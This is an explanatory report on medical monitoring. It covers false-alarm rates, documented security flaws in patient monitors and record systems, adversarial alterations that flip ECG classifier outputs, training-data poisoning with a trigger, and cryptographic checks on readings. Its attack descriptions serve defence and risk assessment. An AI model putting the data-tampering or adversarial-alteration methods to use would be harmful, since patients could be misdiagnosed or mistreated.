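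Even a very specific detector can produce false alerts for many people if they use it every day. Suppose someone without atrial fibrillation records an ECG daily for 90 days, and the software wrongly flags 0.6% of recordings. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alert is 1 − 0.994⁹⁰, or 42%. A specificity of 99.4% per recording is therefore 58% per person over the 90 days. A study should state whether its specificity is per recording, per month or per person.

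### False alarms at the bedside

Hospital monitors check patients so often that even a tiny error rate can produce many false alarms. A detector that judges a new ten-second window of ECG every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day. With a specificity of 99.9%, it would raise about nine false alarms a day for each patient, or about 170 on a ward with 20 patients.

The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015 was a public competition to reduce false alarms in intensive care. Its organisers cited reports that up to 86% of alarms there were false. The rate depends on the unit, the type of alarm and the definition of a false alarm.

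The competition organisers collected 1,250 recordings in which a bedside monitor had raised an alarm for one of five life-threatening heart rhythms, such as a stopped heart or an extremely fast heartbeat. Experts judged whether each alarm was true. Each recording contained two ECG leads and at least one pulse signal, so a program could check whether the signals agreed. The organisers released 750 recordings for training and kept 500 hidden for testing. Programs could use only the data from before the alarm in one part of the competition, and could also use the 30 seconds after it in the other.

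Of the 750 training alarms, 456 were false, but the share varied greatly by type. Only nine of the 140 alarms for an extremely fast heartbeat were false, compared with 52 of the 58 for ventricular flutter or fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers beat too fast or too chaotically to pump properly. This rhythm is rare, and noise on an ECG can resemble it. A single threshold for silencing alarms would therefore work badly for some types.

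The score made silencing a true alarm much more costly than leaving a false one on:

score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

TP is the number of true alarms the program kept, TN the number of false alarms it silenced, FP the number of false alarms it kept, and FN the number of true alarms it silenced. On the training recordings, a program that kept every alarm would score 39, and one that silenced every alarm 24. The best program that used only data from before the alarm scored about 81 on the hidden recordings. This is good evidence that software can remove many false alarms. However, the recordings contained only events that had triggered an alarm, so the results don't measure how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

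False alarms also make staff less responsive to true ones. Nurses who hear many false or unimportant alarms respond more slowly, turn the volume down or ignore some alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. A more sensitive detector can therefore help fewer patients. Suppose one detector catches 95% of emergencies but raises so many false alarms that nurses respond promptly to only 60% of its alerts. They would reach 57% of emergencies in time. If another detector caught 85% and nurses responded promptly to 90% of its alerts, they would reach about 77%.

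It is hard to tell how much alarm fatigue contributes to any particular missed response. In the ward trial where 28% of cases had no documented response to an alert, for example, some nurses may have been busy with other patients or responded without recording it. A hospital that changes a threshold should therefore measure how quickly staff respond as well as how many alarms sound.

### Counting false alarms per week

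For a patient monitored at home, the number of false alarms per week is often more useful than specificity, because the clinic can use it to estimate its workload. In the myasthenia gravis study by Stein and colleagues, allowing two false alarms per patient per week instead of one raised sensitivity from 65% to 82%.

The model classified each patient once a day, so one false alarm per patient per week corresponds to a specificity of roughly 86%. Over the 12-week study, that means about 360 false alarms for 30 patients. Lowering the threshold to allow two a week would add another 360. If the group had 20 deteriorations in that time, the lower threshold would detect three or four more of them, with about 100 extra false alarms for each additional deterioration detected.

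Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. Sending a short message to ask how the patient feels takes little effort, but Stein and colleagues note that a false alarm could also lead to a recommendation for emergency evaluation. If a deterioration is missed, the patient may reach a crisis and need help to breathe. Stein and colleagues describe one to two false alarms a week as acceptable in their summary, but they write in their discussion that researchers still need to define the acceptable level.

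The sensitivities may also be hard to reproduce at the same alarm rate. Stein and colleagues tested many thresholds on their 30 patients and read off the sensitivity at each false alarm rate, but they did not fix a threshold in advance and test it on a new group. A clinic that used one of their thresholds might get more or fewer false alarms than expected.

Patients with frequent flare-ups might accept a higher false alarm rate than those whose disease is well controlled, because a larger share of their alarms would be correct (a higher positive predictive value). Suppose one patient deteriorates every month and another once a year, and for both the model has a sensitivity of 65% and gives one false alarm a week. Over a year, the first patient would have about eight correct alarms and 52 false ones, so 13% of the alarms would be correct. For the second patient, it would be about 1%.

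## How medical data can be altered: demonstrations and known cases

Evidence that someone could alter medical data comes in four kinds, which support very different conclusions.

| Evidence | What it establishes | How much is public |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a product | An attacker might be able to alter data | A great deal, because regulators publish warnings and recalls |
| A laboratory demonstration | Researchers altered data under conditions they controlled | A moderate amount, much of it on recorded files |
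| A confirmed attack | A real attacker broke into a hospital or company | A great deal on stolen data and outages, very little on altered readings |
| Proven harm from a falsified reading | A false reading led to treatment that injured a patient | Little or none |

### Flaws in products

Hodson (2026), in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices*, reports that 53% of hospital equipment has critical security flaws and that hospitals take an average of 491 days to install critical security updates. These figures come from a company announcing a project to speed up such updates, so it had a reason to choose striking ones.

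In March 2026, the FDA classified GE HealthCare's correction to software that displays mammograms and other medical images as a Class II recall, the middle of three levels of seriousness (Iversen, 2026, *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall*). According to the FDA recall record, a flaw in the software could let an unauthorised person manipulate data, but this is not evidence that anyone changed an image.

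### The Contec CMS8000 patient monitor

On January 30, 2025, two US agencies warned hospitals about the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made monitor that displays vital signs such as heartbeat, blood pressure and temperature. A Florida company, Epsimed, sells the same monitor as the MN-120. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) lists three problems. An unauthorised person might be able to control the monitor remotely. The monitor's software contained a "backdoor", a hidden function that can bypass security controls. Once connected to the internet, the monitor sent patient data outside the hospital.

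The other agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warns in *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* that a malfunctioning monitor could lead staff to respond wrongly to a patient's vital signs. CISA adds in *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* that an attacker could affect all the vulnerable monitors on a network at once. A nurse who replaced a suspect monitor with another of the same model might see a second false reading.

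The FDA said it knew of no cybersecurity incidents, injuries or deaths related to these flaws, and CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting them. The FDA still told hospitals to stop using any monitor that depended on remote viewing and to disconnect the rest from their networks. It also asked staff to look for displayed readings that didn't match the patient's condition.

The security company Claroty disputed part of the warning within days. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* concludes that the cause was most likely an insecure design. The main evidence is that Contec and its resellers print the supposedly hidden internet address in their manuals and tell hospitals to use it. Claroty still wanted hospitals to prioritize the problem, because the design could leak patient data and expose the monitors to malicious software.

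This disagreement is mostly about intent. A deliberate backdoor would suggest that someone had planned to collect data or control the monitors, whereas a design mistake is a flaw that anyone who finds it could exploit. The danger to a patient whose monitor shows a false value is the same either way. In February 2025, CISA updated its advisory to include another flaw that Claroty had reported, but kept the word "backdoor".

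In a demonstration at its own conference in 2022, more than two years before the government warning, Claroty used the flaw to display fake vital signs on one of these Contec monitors and to make the monitor unusable. There are no known hospital attacks or injuries involving the flaw.

Contec has since released a software patch, which the FDA announced on July 2, 2025, in its latest listed update on the case. The patch removes the monitor's networking, so staff can see the readings only beside the patient, and a hospital that wants to watch patients from a central station needs a different monitor.

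It is hard to tell how many monitors still lack the patch. A security consultant told SC Media that resellers may have rebranded the monitors and sold them to clinics and home-care services, and that exact numbers are hard to find. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Issues Subpoenas to Companies Selling Medical Devices* (2025) accuses Contec of concealing serious security problems. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it does not settle whether the accusation is true.

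### Experiments on ECG classifiers

Claroty's demonstration changed what a person would see on the screen. Researchers have also created adversarial examples of ECGs, recordings altered so slightly that a doctor sees the same heart rhythm but a classifier's output changes.

The best-known experiment appeared in Nature Medicine in 2020. An earlier version, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019), used a neural network that sorted short single-lead ECGs into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (AF), another rhythm or noise. The network was right about 88% of the time on the three types of heart rhythm. After the researchers altered the test recordings, 74% of the ECGs it had originally classified correctly, across all four categories, received a different label. The changes to the AF recordings were meant to make the network label them "normal", an error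 that could leave a patient's stroke risk untreated.

Two specialists looked at 250 pairs of original and altered ECGs. On average, they judged that 246.5 pairs showed the same type of rhythm. When asked to pick out the altered recording from a pair, they were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A specialist would therefore usually diagnose an altered ECG correctly without noticing the alteration.

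Physician review should therefore catch most false AF labels. It is less effective against false "normal" labels, because a clinic that reviews only flagged recordings would never check those labels.

Han and colleagues worked only with digital files and had full knowledge of the network. They thought a hacker would have difficulty repeating the result on data from a real device, according to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020).

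Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, used physical equipment to test whether altering ECG signals could make a classifier label normal heartbeats as abnormal. After trying the same alterations in a computer simulation, they recorded a healthy volunteer's ECG in two-minute trials. Each trial included 40 attempts, and they ran ten trials for each of two types of abnormal beat.

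| Experiment | What the researchers altered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Digital recordings | 74% of correctly classified ECGs |
| Ono and colleagues, simulation | Digital heartbeats | 65% for early beats from the upper chambers, 56% for early beats from the lower chambers |
| Ono and colleagues, physical equipment | A live ECG from one volunteer | About 5 in 40 (12%) and 3 in 40 (8%) for the same two types |

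The 74% and the 3 to 5 successes in 40 are not directly comparable, because Han and colleagues changed the diagnosis of a whole recording, while Ono and colleagues changed the labels a different classifier gave to single beats. The two experiments by Ono and colleagues make a fairer comparison, since they used the same classifier and the same alterations. The alterations succeeded about a fifth as often on a live signal as in simulation for one type of beat, and about a seventh as often for the other. Ono and colleagues suspect that noise in the equipment and imperfect matching to the volunteer's heartbeat explain some of the drop.

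The successful attempts would also be unlikely to change anyone's treatment. Even without interference, the classifier wrongly labelled about 12 of the volunteer's 150 heartbeats as early beats from the upper chambers, and five more would raise the total to about 17. The experiment did not test whether the equipment could hide an illness, because the volunteer had none.

Ono and colleagues concluded that a real attack would require a hospital insider with access to the device and knowledge of the classifier, and that an ECG specialist who looked at the trace would become suspicious. However, they tested only one volunteer and one classifier with prototype equipment, so their result does not show the most a skilled attacker could do.

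A high attack success rate on digital files shows that a classifier is fragile, but the risk to patients also depends on how often someone gains control of the data and how often a person checks the result. An attacker who already controls the data may not need an adversarial example. They could, for instance, substitute a false glucose value, which appears as a number with no waveform for a doctor to inspect.

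Jia and Liao (2025) later reported in *SCAR* that the same tiny alteration does not work well on everyone, because heart waveforms differ too much between people. They therefore created more visible forgeries, intended to deceive clinicians as well as software. They propose using these forgeries to train classifiers to resist tampering and clinicians to recognise it.

*ConformalShift* (2026) studied a monitor that adjusts its threshold each time it learns a patient's confirmed diagnosis. Changing the order in which genuine cases reached the monitor changed its later decisions, even though every ECG was left unchanged. Checking that each recording is genuine would not detect this, so a monitor of this kind also needs protection for the order of its data.

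Researchers have also demonstrated attacks on a device that treats patients. *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker* (Laskov, 2026) describes work by Marie Moe, who depends on a pacemaker herself, and two colleagues. Their attacks worked only at close range, which limits how many patients one attacker could reach, whereas the Contec flaw could affect a whole network of monitors.

### Corrupted training data

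An attacker could also corrupt the examples from which a detector learns. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a review of attacks on systems that use body signals, distinguishes this from altering the readings given to a finished detector. It cites an image-recognition experiment in which researchers added corrupted pictures to the training data. The trained model then gave the same answer, chosen by the researchers, for every picture that included a particular pair of sunglasses.

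Corrupted training data can affect everyone who uses a detector for as long as they use it, whereas an altered reading affects one patient and only while the tampering continues. When the training data is corrupted, each patient's readings are still genuine, so repeating a measurement or replacing a sensor will not help. The developer has to find the bad examples, remove them and train the detector again.

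Wrong labels can have the same effect without an attacker, and an ordinary test may not reveal them. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 AF recordings, but someone has labelled 200 of them "no AF", by mistake or on purpose. A detector that learned from the same kind of error flags the other 800 and misses these 200. Its measured sensitivity is 800 out of 800, or 100%, but its true sensitivity is 80%. Testing it on recordings that different people collected and labelled is more likely to expose the problem.

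### Stolen data and outages

Most confirmed attacks on health care involve stolen data or systems that stop working. In September, the Thai news outlet Post Today (2026) counted at least ten medical technology companies attacked since the start of the year. The effects included computer outages, leaked health data and disrupted treatment.

Attackers stole data from the device maker Medtronic but are not known to have changed any device readings. SC Media's *Medtronic warns patients of data exposure following April cyberattack* (2026) reports that someone had access to the company's corporate network for nearly a week. The exposed data included names, Social Security numbers and health information, so patients may face fraud or a loss of privacy. A criminal group said it had stolen more than nine million records. Medtronic said the attack did not affect the function or safety of its devices.

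Attackers can also move much faster than hospitals usually update their equipment. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, a free patient-record system. According to ThreatRoundup's *OpenEMR Attacked a Day After Disclosure* (2026), attacks began one day after a group of flaws in the system was published. In November, a security company recorded more than 1,000 attacks on decoy servers it had set up. The attackers stole database passwords and installed software that gave them continued access. Because the servers were decoys, the attacks show what intruders were trying to do but not how many real clinics they reached.

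The strongest evidence of harm to patients comes from outages. In 2021, ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, disabled four hospitals in San Diego. At nearby hospitals, the median waiting-room time rose by 48% and the number of patients who left without being seen rose by 128%, according to research summarised by Cybersecurity Dive. A second study found that people with cardiac arrest had worse outcomes at hospitals near one hit by ransomware than elsewhere. Both studies were observational, but delay is a plausible cause of the worse outcomes because cardiac arrest needs treatment within minutes.

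Staff usually notice an outage because the screen goes blank or the records will not open, and they can switch to paper and bedside checks. They get no such warning when a reading is false, or when the software keeps showing the last value it received before an outage.

### Evidence of harm from falsified readings

To prove that a falsified reading harmed someone, an investigator would have to show what the sensor originally measured, that an attacker changed it, and that a clinician or patient acted on the false value. The investigator would also have to show that this action, not the illness, caused the injury. None of the attacks described above comes with evidence of this kind.

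The lack of known cases is some reason to think such attacks are rare. Criminals can make money from ransom payments and stolen records, but changing one patient's oxygen reading usually earns them nothing. Altering data can sometimes be profitable, however. Ono and colleagues suggest that hospital staff could falsify results to charge for unnecessary procedures, and Han and colleagues mention insurance claims and clinical trials.

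Accidental errors are much better documented than attacks, and on present evidence a wrong reading is far more likely to come from a fault than from an attacker. In May 2026, GE HealthCare warned customers about image-viewing software that could open the previous patient's scan instead of the one a doctor had selected. According to the FDA record, the software gave no warning when this happened. Faulty sensors have a clearer link to injury, as the recall of Abbott's glucose sensors showed.

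A weakness of this comparison is that a falsified reading can easily be mistaken for a fault. If a hospital replaces the sensor and nobody examines the stored data, the hospital may record the event as an equipment problem. US breach reports are unlikely to correct the error. Health-care providers must promptly report breaches that affect 500 or more patients, but Christian Dameff, co-director of a centre for health-care cybersecurity at the University of California San Diego, told a conference in August 2026 that the reports contain too little information to be useful.

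## Authenticating devices and protecting readings in transit

When an oxygen reading of 88% arrives from a patient's home, the clinic needs to know which device sent it, which patient the device was measuring, whether anyone changed the number in transit, and whether it is current. Cryptography, which protects messages with secret keys, can identify the device and reveal changes, and with a counter and a clock it can also reveal old messages. It cannot identify the patient, because that depends on who is wearing the sensor and whether the clinic's records link the sensor to the right person.

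### Encryption, tags, signatures and certificates

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. This keeps a sensor reading private, but with some kinds of encryption, a person who cannot read the message can still alter it, and the receiver will decrypt the altered version without noticing. Modern systems therefore usually combine encryption with a check for changes.

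A message authentication code provides that check. The device and the receiver share a secret key. The device puts the key and the message through a mathematical function, which produces a short string called a tag:

tag = MAC(key, message)

The device sends the tag with the message. The receiver recalculates the tag with its own copy of the key, and if even one digit of the message has changed, the two tags will almost certainly differ. Someone without the key would have to guess the tag, and the chance of guessing a 128-bit tag correctly is 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

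Because the device and the clinic hold the same key, either could have made the tag. The clinic can check that a reading came from the device, but it can't prove to an insurer or a court that its own staff didn't write it. A digital signature solves this with two keys. The device signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A manufacturer, a telehealth company and a hospital can all check the same reading without being able to forge one. However, signatures take much more computation than tags.

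A public key is useful only to someone who knows whose it is. A device certificate identifies the device that a public key belongs to, and is signed by an organisation the receiver already trusts. Servers have certificates too, so a device can tell whether it has reached the right one. This protection fails if the device doesn't check the server's certificate properly. *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025), a review of attacks and defences, lists a wireless syringe pump from Smiths Medical with this fault. An outsider might have been able to intercept the pump's communications, although the review cites no demonstration.

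Tags and signatures do not expire by themselves, so a genuine message from last week would still pass the check if someone sent it again. To prevent this, the device numbers its messages, adding one each time, and the receiver rejects any message whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted.

### Checking one oxygen reading

Suppose a home oximeter sends a message containing its device number, a message number, the time and the oxygen saturation, with a tag that covers all four. The last message the receiver accepted was number 4,209.

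| Message that arrives | Tag check | Counter check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 4,210, oxygen 88% | Passes | Passes, because 4,210 is above 4,209 | Accepted |
| Number 4,211, oxygen changed from 87% to 97% | Fails | Not needed | Rejected |
| Number 3,900, a genuine 97% from earlier in the week | Passes | Fails, because 3,900 is below 4,210 | Rejected |
| The same old message, renumbered 4,211 | Fails, because the tag covers the number | Not needed | Rejected |

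The receiver has to check the tag before it updates its counter. Otherwise a forged message with a very high number would make it refuse every genuine message that followed.

The counter also reveals missing messages. If message 4,214 follows message 4,211, two readings have not arrived. But the receiver can detect this gap only when the next message arrives, so it also needs to issue a warning if no message arrives within a set time.

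A counter proves the order of messages but not their age. If the connection fails after message 4,210 and message 4,211 arrives 40 minutes late, the late message passes both checks, although the patient's oxygen may have changed since. The receiver therefore has to check the age separately, either by comparing the time in the message with its own clock, allowing for a small difference between the two, or by sending the device a random number that the reply must include. The random number proves that the device wrote the reply after receiving the request. Late readings are still useful as history, so the software should store them under the time of measurement and keep them off the live display.

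If software silently discards an oxygen saturation reading of 88% because its authentication tag is invalid, it may hide a real emergency. The software should instead keep the reading out of the patient's record and ask someone to take a new measurement.

### Keys from manufacture to disposal

All of these checks depend on the right devices having the right keys. *On the difficulty of using patient's physiological signals in cryptographic protocols* (Marin, Argones Rúa and colleagues, 2019) describes secure and efficient key management in wearable and implanted devices as a fundamental unsolved problem.

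| Stage | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The maker gives each device its own secret key | If all devices share one key, anyone who extracts it can imitate all of them |
| Pairing | The patient or clinic confirms that the device has connected to the right phone or gateway | The device connects to a neighbour's phone or an attacker's |
| Use | The device and receiver agree on a new temporary key for each session | One key used for years exposes years of readings if it leaks |
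| Update | The device checks the maker's signature before installing new software | Altered software gains the use of the device's keys |
| Loss | The clinic reports the loss, and every receiver stops accepting the device's key | A receiver with an old list still accepts it |
| Disposal | The clinic erases the keys and ends the link to the patient | The next user's readings go into the previous patient's record |

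Pairing is difficult because the two devices have no shared secret yet, so someone has to confirm the connection by another route, such as typing in a code printed on the sensor or checking that both screens show the same number. CISA found that, during an update, the Contec monitor could replace its own files with ones from a remote computer without checking a signature.

Sutradhar and Venkatesh (2026), in *Post-Quantum Authentication Protocol for Internet of Medical Things*, describe certificate systems as mature and able to work across products, but expensive to run when a hospital has many kinds of hardware. Staff have to issue and distribute certificates, store the keys, and cancel the certificates of lost devices. They also have to renew certificates before they expire. Otherwise, a working sensor's readings start to fail authentication, leaving a gap in the clinic's data that neither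 illness nor an attack caused.

A clinic also needs to keep the public keys of devices it no longer uses, because it may have to check an old signature years later. Sutradhar and Venkatesh are concerned that a large quantum computer could break the most common kinds of signature within the lifetime of medical records. They therefore propose a signature based on a different mathematical problem, which researchers expect to be hard even for quantum computers.

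### Matching the device to the patient

A cryptographic key identifies a device, and a database entry usually links that device to a patient. If the entry is wrong, the reading will go into the wrong patient's record even if cryptography protects it in transit. Cryptography also would not have prevented the fault in Nova Biomedical's glucose meter, which attached the previous patient's details to a result before sending it.

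Each record linking a device to a patient needs a start and an end date, and software must use the time of measurement to match readings to patients. For example, a clinic might lend an oximeter to one patient until March 10 and to another from March 12. If the device reconnects on March 12 and uploads a reading from March 9, software that uses the time of arrival will assign the reading to the second patient.

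Sutradhar and Venkatesh include the patient's identifier in the signed message, so moving a reading to another patient's record in transit invalidates the signature. But the device signs whatever identifier staff have entered, so the signature is still valid if they enter the wrong one or if a husband tries on his wife's oximeter at home.

An ECG sensor could in principle recognise its wearer, because the shape of the heartbeat differs between people. Meltzer and Luengo (2025), in *ECG-Based Biometric Recognition*, surveyed studies from 2001 to 2024, most of which found that ECGs distinguish people, but not perfectly. The model described earlier, which identified which of 23 patients a 16-second ECG came from, was wrong 5% of the time. At that rate, it would make about 270 errors in a day of continuous recording.

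Meltzer and Luengo also note that a person's ECG changes over the years and with heart rate, so people may have to register again from time to time. A new heart condition can also alter the ECG enough to fail the identity check, and software that discarded the recording as someone else's would lose evidence of the illness. After a failed match, it is better to keep the data and ask the patient who was wearing the sensor.

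### Batteries, old equipment and emergencies

Small sensors have little power to spare for cryptography. Lim, Park and Park (2026), in *A PUF-Based Secure and Lightweight Authentication Protocol for Medical IoT Environments*, estimated the energy that six authentication schemes use to start one session between a user, a gateway and a sensor. The estimates ranged from 2.8 to 175.8 millijoules, and the estimate for their own scheme was 4.0. The two schemes with the highest estimates rely on elliptic curves, a common basis for public-key cryptography.

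How often sessions start can affect battery life more than the choice of scheme. A typical coin battery stores roughly 2,400 joules. If the sensor supplied all the energy for each session and started one every minute, the most energy-intensive scheme would drain the battery in nine or ten days, and Lim and colleagues' scheme would drain it in about 14 months. With one session a day, even the most energy-intensive scheme would take decades. These estimates are better for ranking the schemes than for predicting battery life, because Lim and colleagues assumed that the sensor, phone and gateway all draw 10.88 watts while calculating, which is far more than a skin patch could supply.

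Sending a 256-bit tag also uses energy, about 0.17 millijoules based on the radio energy use that Lim and colleagues assumed. If a sensor sent one with every reading, once a second, the tags alone would drain the same coin battery in less than six months. Sending one tag for each minute of readings would cut this energy use to a sixtieth, but the receiver would have to wait up to a minute before it could trust a reading, and one damaged value would make the whole minute's readings fail the check. These drawbacks may be acceptable when monitoring a resting pulse, but less so when a patient's oxygen is falling.

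Old equipment often can't run these checks. H-ISAC's *Active exploitations of an 11 year old critical telnetd vulnerability* (2026), a bulletin from a group that shares security warnings among health organisations, mentions older patient monitors, infusion pumps and laboratory machines that lack modern security protocols. A hospital can connect such a monitor to a newer gateway that encrypts and tags its readings. Protection then starts at the gateway, so changes to readings on the cable from the monitor would go unnoticed.

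Emergencies require looser access control. If a patient with an implant collapses in another city, the local hospital has no key to the implant, and being locked out could delay treatment. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues in Modern Healthcare Systems* (2020) cites several proposed solutions. One stores an emergency key in a tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light. Others give access to any device close enough to the patient, or use a wearable guardian that controls access to the implant. Each solution gives up some security. Emergency staff have to know about the tattoo, and being close to a patient doesn't prove that someone is a doctor.

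### Gateways and interface engines

Many sensors can't send data directly to a hospital. A Bluetooth patch, for example, sends its reading to a phone or home gateway, which typically decrypts it and encrypts it again before sending it over the internet. Anyone who controls the phone or gateway can change the reading between those two steps, even though both links are secure. The hospital would then receive a false reading with a valid authentication tag, because the tag was created after the change.

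The same thing happens inside the hospital when an interface engine, the software that passes messages between systems, translates them from one format to another. If it receives a glucose level as 3.2 mmol/L and forwards it as 58 mg/dL, the level is the same, but the device's original tag no longer matches the message. Sutradhar and Venkatesh point out that even an extra space or a different order of fields makes a signature fail, so every message in their design follows one fixed layout.

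The engine can check the device's tag, translate the message and add its own tag. The record system then has to trust the engine, because the new tag proves only that the engine sent the message. If the conversion is misconfigured, the wrong number will arrive with a valid tag. It is safer to keep the original signed message alongside the translated one. This takes more storage, but an investigator can later compare the two to find out whether the number changed before or after it reached the engine.

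Mirth Connect is an interface engine from NextGen Healthcare. BankInfoSecurity's *NextGen Mirth Connect Flaws Expose Downstream System Logins* reports that hundreds of organisations in more than 40 countries use it, and that it typically holds login details for the systems it connects. On December 1, 2026, CISA published an advisory on the product, which JVN, Japan's vulnerability database, lists in *CISA ICS Advisory / ICS Medical Advisory* (2026).

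The HIPAA Journal's *High Severity Vulnerabilities Identified in NextGen Healthcare Mirth Connect* reports three serious flaws that a security researcher found in Mirth Connect 4.7.1 and earlier versions. The flaws could expose files and stored passwords or stop the software from working, and NextGen fixed them in version 4.7.2. The main risks described are stolen data and outages, not altered readings. But an intruder with stolen passwords might be able to log in to a connected system and change data there, even if traffic between the systems is encrypted.

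Abhinav Agarwal, the researcher who found the three flaws, told The HIPAA Journal that a hospital may not know it has Mirth Connect, because other companies build it into products with different names. It could therefore miss the warning and leave the flaws in place. In May 2024, CISA added an earlier critical flaw in Mirth Connect to its list of flaws already used in attacks, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Critical NextGen Healthcare Mirth Connect Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation*.

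The stored patient record also needs protection, because someone who can edit it does not need to interfere with messages on their way there. *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR* (Starks, 2026) reports that attackers targeted OpenEMR, a record system that serves 200 million patients, within a day of its flaws becoming public.

### Lightweight protocols and hardware fingerprints

Researchers have published many authentication protocols for small medical sensors. Some avoid storing a key, which a thief could copy by opening the sensor, and use a physical unclonable function (PUF) instead. A PUF relies on tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip respond differently to the same input. The gateway records some inputs and responses when staff register the sensor. To authenticate the sensor later, it sends one of those inputs, and only the right chip should be able to produce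 the matching response.

Lee, Kook and colleagues (2025) proposed *LAMT*, a protocol of this kind, and checked it with ProVerif, which searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. Sixteen months later, Lim and colleagues reported that an eavesdropper on LAMT's messages could, under certain conditions, work out another user's session key and track that user across sessions. Someone who stole the gateway's database could also recover session keys.

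LAMT was itself a response to a flawed protocol. Lee, Kook and colleagues trace the series back to a 2019 protocol that had problems with password changes and clocks. Its 2020 replacement was vulnerable to password guessing and impersonation, and the next one, from 2022, allowed an attacker to impersonate a sensor. *Lightweight and Efficient Authentication and Key Distribution Scheme for Cloud-Assisted IoT* also starts from weaknesses in an earlier design. Its scheme moves the heavy calculations from the sensor to the cloud, which saves battery but could prevent new sessions from starting when the internet connection is down.

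Lim and colleagues checked their replacement for LAMT with three formal methods and found no attack. This is useful evidence, but LAMT had also passed a formal check. Such a check covers only the attacks and assumptions in the model, and an outside researcher may question something the designers took for granted. Lim and colleagues, for example, assume that the hardware fingerprint is stable, although heat or a change in voltage can alter a chip's response. They did not test the fingerprint in extreme conditions. A wrong response makes the session fail and restart, so an unreliable chip would cause gaps in the data. They also ran their timing tests on a Raspberry Pi, which is much more powerful than most sensors.

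Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure and Efficient Authentication Scheme with Privacy Protection*, call existing proposals impractical because of their security and performance problems. Their own protocol combines signatures with message authentication codes and avoids certificates. Given this history, a device should use a standard protocol such as TLS, which also protects websites, if it has enough power. Far more people have tried to break TLS than have examined any of these newer designs.

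### Keys made from heartbeats

Two devices on the same body can measure the same heartbeat, which could give them a shared secret without a code or password. *Heart-Based Biometric Protocols* (2022) reviews proposals since 2003 for using heart signals in security. In *H2B* (2019), a wristband and a pacemaker both measure the slight, unpredictable variation in the time between beats and turn it into a shared key. If each interval supplied four random bits, a 128-bit key would take 32 intervals, or about half a minute.

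The two devices have to derive exactly the same key from slightly different measurements. If one measures an interval as 814 milliseconds and the other as 816, rounding to the nearest ten gives 810 and 820, and the keys don't match. The software must therefore correct small errors without revealing the key. *SigK* (2026) adds that the pulse takes time to travel through the body, which makes the measurements hard to synchronise.

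This would be harder still in some patients. In atrial fibrillation, a weak beat may appear on the ECG but produce no pulse at the wrist, so the two devices would measure different intervals. A pacemaker that keeps the heart at a steady rate removes much of the variation that makes the key hard to guess.

A heartbeat is also less private than a random number. *SigK* uses remote PPG, which measures the pulse from video of the skin, so a camera may be able to pick up some of the same information. *H2B* assumes that every device on the body that can measure the heartbeat is trustworthy, including a cheap fitness band with poor security. Marin and colleagues found serious weaknesses in two well-known protocols based on body signals. For a sensor that a patient can hold and read, a printed pairing code is simpler and easier to check.

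### Blockchain records

In a blockchain-style ledger, each entry includes a short digest calculated from the previous entry. Altering an old entry changes its digest, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Sutradhar and Venkatesh use such a ledger to store public keys and a trust score for each patient's device. The score rises when the gateway accepts a message and falls when it rejects one. They keep names and medical details off the ledger because deleting anything from it would break the chain.

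The ledger makes later changes visible but doesn't show whether an entry was true to begin with. Sutradhar and Venkatesh acknowledge that a ledger alone does not verify data and that signatures must do so. If one company keeps the only copy, it can also hide a change by rewriting an entry and recalculating every digest after it.

An attacker who gains control of a device can use its real key to send false readings, which the gateway will accept, and the trust score will rise. Forged messages sent in an honest patient's name would fail the gateway's check and could lower that patient's score.

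Sutradhar and Venkatesh also tested checking many signatures together. This took 26 milliseconds for 100 devices, compared with 125 milliseconds when the signatures were checked one at a time. The slower figure came from a simulation that assigned exactly 1.25 milliseconds to each signature, so the comparison is weak evidence of a speed advantage. A speed test also can't show how hard the signatures are to forge.

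### Valid signatures on wrong readings

A signature proves that a particular key signed a particular message. If an oximeter has slipped halfway off a finger and reads 84% when the true saturation is 96%, the device will sign 84%, and the reading will pass every check on the way to the clinic. An accurate reading taken while the patient's husband is wearing the device will pass the same checks, even though it describes the wrong person.

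A compromised device is harder to recognise. Sutradhar and Venkatesh note that its signatures may still pass because the attacker is using the genuine key. Cancelling the key stops the false readings, but someone must first realise that the device is unreliable. The evidence for that has to come from the readings themselves, a conflicting reading from a second sensor, or a nurse who sees that the patient's condition does not match the number on the screen.

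## Detecting altered data with machine learning

Because a false reading can carry a valid signature, researchers are also training detectors to find altered data. Some detectors flag readings that do not fit the patient's other readings or recent history. Others analyze the network traffic that carries the readings, including the size, timing and addresses of the messages.

| Event | Possible sign in the readings | Possible sign in the traffic |
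|---|---|---|
| Someone changes one sensor's readings on the way to the server | A mismatch with the other sensors | Delays or an unfamiliar address |
| Someone takes over a device and sends false readings at the usual times | A mismatch with the other sensors | None |
| A flood of messages overwhelms the gateway | A gap | A huge increase in messages |
| A sensor comes loose | A mismatch with the other sensors | None |
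| The patient deteriorates | A change in several sensors | None |

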